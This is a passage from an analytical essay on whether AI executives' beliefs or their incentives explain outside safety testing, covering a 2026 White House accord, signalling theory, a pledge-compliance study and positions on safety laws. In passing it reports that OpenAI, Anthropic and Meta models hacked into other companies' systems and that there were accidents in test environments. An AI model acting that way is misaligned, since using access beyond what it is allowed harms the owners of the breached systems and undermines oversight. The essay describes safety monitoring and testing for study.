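Three months after holding out, Zuckerberg reportedly gave Trump the idea for an accord that included outside scrutiny. The White House published it on 29 September, signed by Trump, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. The account of the dinner comes from one unnamed person.

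webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and a committee of independent board members receives everyone's reports.

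Those layers don't require an outsider to test a model before release. The outsider checks the company's controls, which is closer to the Illinois audit than to what SecureBio or UK AISI does. The word "evaluator" could cover more than that, and a good assessment of whether a company can detect hacking might well involve letting a model try to hack something. But a developer could keep the promise by having an auditor visit once a year and never use the model. The accord also doesn't set a deadline, specify how much access the outsider gets, or require publication.

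Leaders with very different views could therefore sign the accord. Huang, who thinks talk of AI doom is harmful, signed the same text as Amodei. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. Signing required little new from any of them, so the signatures are weak evidence of what any of these men believes.

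The accord's timing is more informative. When it was signed, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked into other companies' systems, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports these pressures alongside the accord. The signatories publicly conceded that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

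All this looks like an attempt to pre-empt regulation, but Trump promised the same day not to limit AI development or support calls for guardrails, so the companies had little to fear from him. They may have been thinking of Congress, the states or a later president. Trump may also have needed the accord more than they did, since his party was about to face voters who were anxious about AI. If so, the companies still had an incentive, but it was to do a favour for a government they wanted to work with rather than to avoid a law.

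The accord also fits what Meta had done in June. A company that was willing to hire evaluators but slow to admit government testers would naturally prefer a system that lets each company pick its own auditor. This is a guess about Zuckerberg's reasons, and it depends on a single anonymous account of where the idea came from. But it explains both episodes without assuming that his level of worry about AI changed between June and September.

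Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The 2023 promise created none either, and within a year it had led to little outside testing. Unlike in 2023, several of the signatories now have evaluators they have worked with for years.

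### Did the models change everything?

A possible rival to both accounts is that testing grew because the models became more dangerous, and leaders, officials and voters all noticed. In the decision rule, a more capable model raises R as well as p, because frightened voters press governments to act and governments press companies. Testing and government pressure would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

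Much of the 2026 record fits. The August framework was about hacking and came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. The accord's signatories promised to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and Mascellino connects that wording to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Rugaber and colleagues quote Altman saying that the company was pacing its progress, sometimes by not training a model at all. No law required OpenAI to stop the rollout, and doing so was presumably a bigger sacrifice than signing the accord.

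The break-ins, however, became public only in the summer, so they can't explain the May agreements. Models had been getting better at finding software flaws for months, and that broader rise in ability might explain the agreements.

Capability explains testing less well over a longer period. Models improved a lot between the summer of 2023 and the spring of 2024, while outside evaluation nearly disappeared. Capability also doesn't explain differences between developers well. DeepSeek and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, have released strong models without naming any outside testers, although dangerous abilities are just as dangerous in Chinese models. At most, greater capability seems to lead to testing where somebody is in a position to ask for it.

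The subjects of xAI's outside tests fit government pressure better than a reaction to what its models could do. Grok 4.6 scored high on virology, but the outside check that xAI disclosed was on hacking, the subject of the government's new framework. If executives had been reacting only to capability, outside tests should have spread to every area where the models became dangerous. This evidence isn't decisive, because xAI had also used outsiders to test Grok 4's hacking ability in 2025, before the government was asking for such tests.

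In a similar case, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to US testers but not to UK AISI. The American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that June, and the British government had used no such power. Anthropic hasn't given a reason, but it may have had a practical one after a summer of accidents in test environments.

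## Can statements be trusted, and can beliefs be separated from incentives?

A leader who did not fear AI could have given the same estimates of catastrophe as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Even if both men mean what they say, their businesses may have shaped their beliefs, or the reverse. In either case, it is hard to tell whether beliefs or business interests explain a company's outside testing.

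### When talk is informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, isn't bound by it, and can't be checked on it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative, but less so as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. In its model, a speaker who knows something the listener needs to know reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

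Suppose a chief executive knows how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A legislator wants the rules to be as strict as the danger warrants, and the chief executive wants them 10 points looser. If the legislator believed exact figures, the chief executive would understate the danger. The chief executive can therefore credibly send at most two messages, "fairly safe" for a danger below 70 and "dangerous" for anything higher. The legislator responds by setting the rules at the midpoint of the range, 35 or 85. When the danger is exactly 70, the chief executive wants rules at 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. Below 70 the chief executive prefers 35, and above 70 prefers 85, so has no reason to lie. If the chief executive wanted the rules 25 points looser, the legislator would learn nothing from either message.

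In this example, the chief executive would rather sound reassuring, so a warning is believable. Real AI leaders may have reasons to sound alarming, since a warning can attract researchers who care about safety, impress investors with the technology's power or, as Mistral's Arthur Mensch suspects, encourage rules that small competitors can't afford. A listener who doesn't know which way the speaker is biased can't correct for the bias.

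### When an action reveals more than talk

Actions can be better evidence than statements, but an action isn't good evidence just because it takes a lot of effort or money. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can identify productive applicants when anyone can claim to be productive. Education can help, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive applicants need less effort or money to get it. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing. This works even if applicants don't think of their education as a signal.

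Suppose the public rewards a company with $20 million of goodwill if its outside testing is long enough, and each week of testing costs $5 million in lost sales. An unworried leader will agree to at most four weeks. A worried leader also values each week at $3 million because the testers might find something dangerous, so each week has a net cost of only $2 million and this leader will agree to up to ten. Only the worried leader would agree to a six-week test, but both would agree to a two-week test, so agreeing to two weeks is no evidence of what a leader believes.

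*Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of cost: public commitments that are embarrassing to abandon, money spent at the start, costs that continue into the future, and costs that the sender can recover later. One example in the full report is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar. Some people in AI safety took this to mean that Anthropic would never lead the race, and were surprised when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, although Anthropic had apparently never made that promise in public. The delay was fair evidence of what Anthropic's leaders thought at the time, but weak evidence of what they would do once they had more to lose.

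### From interviews to delayed releases

The table lists evidence of belief in order of how much sacrifice it requires, from least to most. Most of the examples come from evidence the Future of Life Institute collected for its July 2026 index.

| Evidence | Example | Cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be | Almost none |
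| Signed statement | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Small, since it didn't ask them to do anything |
| Support for a binding law | Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025 | New legal duties, though many matched what Anthropic already did |
| Forgone revenue | Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model in 2026 and forfeited the contract | A contract worth up to $200 million, and some government goodwill |
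| Delayed release | Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 | About two months of public sales |

Even the expensive examples have other explanations. Anthropic refused the Pentagon over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not about losing control of a model. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's limits on military use are a way to build a reputation for responsibility that strengthens its market position. Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs political candidates who support AI safeguards, but it would spend that much in about twelve hours at the rate it agreed to pay SpaceX for computing power.

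Mythos Preview is the strongest case. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE at the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic released a 244-page system card for a model it didn't intend to offer to the public. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. In June it released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public. Anthropic gave up sales in the meantime, but it also avoided possible lawsuits and got publicity for withholding a model as too dangerous. OpenAI restricted access to its GPT-Rosalind model in the same period, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026). As more companies restrict access, doing so becomes weaker evidence that any one leader is unusually worried.

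### What the companies did about safety laws

Positions on safety laws are useful evidence of leaders' beliefs because leaders have to take them on a particular date, often against their company's short-term interests. The record below, again from the Future of Life Institute, covers four American developers.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (lobbying, 2022–23) | None recorded | Lobbied to weaken it | Opposed treating general-purpose models as high-risk | Lobbied to limit it |
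| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Cautious support after changes | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | No formal position | Opposed through a trade group | No public position |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | None recorded | None recorded | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Wanted federal rules to lead | Supported |
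| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group |

OpenAI's decisions don't match how worried Altman said he was. While he was asking the Senate for licensing in 2023, OpenAI lobbied European officials to loosen their rules. After he began to sound more relaxed, it endorsed SB 315. That law requires less than licensing would, so Altman may have become less worried and still found it acceptable.

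The index's reviewers concluded that leaders' safety messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on laws. They called Google "largely uncooperative on policy" despite Hassabis's warnings. At xAI, they contrasted Musk's personal support for SB 1047 with the company's silence on most policy questions. They criticised OpenAI for changing its position on Illinois legislation within a month and for its president's ties to Leading the Future. They also accused it of opposing SB 53, although the institute's own evidence sheet lists no public stance by OpenAI on the bill. OpenAI had written to California's governor asking the state to align its rules with federal ones, which suggests it was at least unenthusiastic about the bill.

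These findings don't show that the leaders are lying. Hassabis doesn't control Google's lobbying, so his statements may be sincere and still be a poor guide to what Google does. But whether a leader is insincere or overruled makes little difference when predicting the company's testing.

### Pledges that became conditional

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it doesn't promise to follow if other developers don't. OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

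Anthropic argues in its defence that if careful developers stop and others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Under its policy, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, and publicly acknowledge the change, before loosening a requirement. In June 2026 both companies endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. But each made this depend on several well-funded companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopping together under terms everyone could verify.

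Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* includes no reply to the index from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. Mistral responded that the index penalises open models and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is also a risk. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. That is a reason to be cautious about the grades, but the changes to the pledges are in the companies' own policies.

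A leader frightened by AI risk could sincerely accept Anthropic's defence, but the same argument was available in 2023, when Anthropic first made its pledge. By 2026 the models had moved closer to the thresholds, and a pause would have cost far more. The US digital rights group CDT (2025) had warned California officials that more capable models may bring in more revenue and so make delay more expensive. Google had already broken a 2023 promise to publish a report with every significant new model.

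Amodei's warnings became sharper in the same months that Anthropic loosened its pledge. This supports the incentives account, at least on pauses. It is weaker evidence about outside testing, because Anthropic's new policy still provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, and a review costs much less than a pause.

### How many promises companies kept

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by 2024 on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from those commitments. They gave a point only if a company's public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

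OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple, which signed last, scored 13%, and the average was 53%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US institute test their models.

The three companies whose leaders are concerned about AI risk scored highest, averaging 80% compared with 69% for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, a difference of about three questions out of 30. The gap between these six companies, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the other ten is three times as large. Being a big developer of advanced models therefore seems to matter more than having a concerned leader, though some of the promises made little sense for smaller companies.

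The study measures what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise but didn't say so gets no credit. Others got credit they hadn't earned. For example, companies that make no audio or images got full marks on watermarking. The scores also can't show whether the promise changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic scored well at the end of 2024 even though AI Lab Watch had found that neither used outside evaluators that spring.

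A simpler count gives a similar result. Twenty companies joined the 2024 Seoul commitments, which required each to publish a safety policy, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies in 2025. If a leader's signature on a public promise predicts so little about whether the company will keep it, what the leader says in an interview probably predicts even less about what the company will do.

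### Beliefs that suit the business

Even if leaders meant everything they said about AI risk, we would still need to know where their beliefs came from. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) reviews evidence that people hold some beliefs partly because the beliefs are comforting or useful. People who have convinced themselves of something are also better at convincing others, which helps when they are raising money.

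They describe three ways in which people protect such beliefs, and each has a counterpart in testing. People at risk of Huntington's disease often refuse a free and accurate test because they don't want bad news, and an optimistic executive could avoid outside testers for the same reason. An executive who does get bad news can explain it away. Finally, people do things partly to prove something to themselves, so a leader might order a short test and take the clean result as proof that they are careful.

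Leaders may skip testing to avoid bad news, in which case the danger seems small to them partly because they didn't test. This possibility complicates the beliefs account, which assumes that unworried leaders skip testing because the danger seems small. Bénabou and Tirole find that analytically able people are often more prone to this kind of motivated reasoning on subjects they care about.

Denial can also spread through a company. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group whose members depend on one another's decisions. When other people's denial makes bad news worse for you, the news is more painful to face, so you have more reason to deny it too. Employees depend on their managers more than managers depend on them, so employees end up sharing the leader's view. When employees agree with their chief executive about AI risk, their agreement may therefore add little independent evidence.

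Bénabou cites a study of managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the market, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. They risked their own money, so they evidently believed in the market, but that belief also suited their business. Similarly, when an AI leader makes a sacrifice for a stated belief, it can show that the leader is sincere, but it doesn't show that the belief is independent of the company's interests.

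Motivated belief could explain why Mensch, who sells open models, finds catastrophe implausible, and why Amodei, whose company has a reputation for safety, finds it plausible. It could also explain why Altman became less worried as OpenAI's business grew. But people also start companies that fit their existing beliefs, and Altman has since watched several generations of models reach the public without catastrophe. One sign of motivated belief is that good news changes a person's mind more than bad news does. To check this, someone would have to record leaders' risk estimates before and after both reassuring and alarming test results, which nobody seems to have done.

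### How Anthropic's founders chose their incentives

Leaders' beliefs also shape their companies' incentives. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. In 2023 Anthropic gave a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to elect some of its directors. It also published a policy that tied its safeguards to tests for dangerous abilities. It kept Claude's weights private, sold mainly to businesses and hired researchers who cared about safety.

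These decisions gave Anthropic cautious customers and safety-minded staff, both of whom reward it for testing. The company then added to this pressure by supporting SB 53 and SB 315.

By 2026 almost any chief executive of Anthropic would have had good reasons to use outside testers. Someone who looked only at that year would credit those incentives, although the founders had chosen many of them because they were worried about AI. A founder who thought the danger was imaginary would probably have hired different people and would have had no reason to set up the trust.

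Some links in this chain are weak. OpenAI and Google also keep their best models closed and sell to businesses, so ordinary commercial motives could have led Anthropic to do the same. The trust and the support for SB 53 are harder to explain that way, unless Fudan University's analysis is right that a reputation for safety was the commercial plan. The founders also did not control the incentives they had created, since Anthropic's success made a unilateral pause much more expensive than in 2023.

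### Why the same data can give different answers

Imagine a large number of developers. Having a worried leader directly adds one week of outside testing, and having cautious customers adds four. Three-quarters of worried leaders have cautious customers, compared with one-quarter of unworried leaders. The averages are then

worried leaders: 1 + (0.75 × 4) = 4 weeks

unworried leaders: 0 + (0.25 × 4) = 1 week

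A researcher who ignores customers will find a three-week gap in testing and attribute all of it to leaders' beliefs, while one who compares only developers with similar customers will find a one-week gap. The correct estimate depends on why worried leaders have cautious customers, which the testing records can't show. If the leaders sought out cautious customers because they were worried, beliefs account for all three weeks. If the customers came first and made the leaders worried, beliefs account for only one week. If leaders' choices explain half the difference in customers, beliefs account for two weeks.

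The comparison of nine developers has this problem too. It counted having a closed flagship as an incentive, but Zuckerberg himself decided to keep Muse Spark's weights private. If he did so partly because he worried about AI risk, and not only to sell access, the comparison attributed some of the effect of his beliefs to incentives.

### Evidence that would help

Internal records would help most. A private memo in which an executive asks for a longer test because a model is frightening would be better evidence than any interview, especially if it was written before the relevant law or lawsuit. Records could also reveal outside tests that a company never announced. A desire for public goodwill can't explain those tests, although fear of liability might.

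Lying under oath is a crime, so it is riskier than lying in an interview, but witnesses still choose what to emphasise. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against Altman, Musk warned jurors that AI could kill everyone, and looking like a founder who cared about safety helped his case.

An unexpected change of leader would help separate beliefs from incentives if it lasted. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without warning in November 2023, but he returned within five days, too soon for the change to affect testing. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board, so the episode changed OpenAI's oversight more than its leadership.

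A rule that binds some developers and not others could separate the effect of pressure from the effect of belief. Suppose two similar developers, one just above the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and one just below, both test for one week before the law. Afterwards the larger one tests for four weeks and the smaller one for two. The law probably caused two of the larger developer's three extra weeks, since the smaller developer's extra week must have had another cause. With enough developers, we could check whether worried leaders respond to the law differently from unworried ones.

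Too few companies are near the threshold to do this, since the leading American developers are all far above it. Comparing xAI, which signed the European code's safety chapter, with Meta, which refused, would mix the effect of the code with whatever beliefs or incentives led xAI to sign and Meta to refuse.
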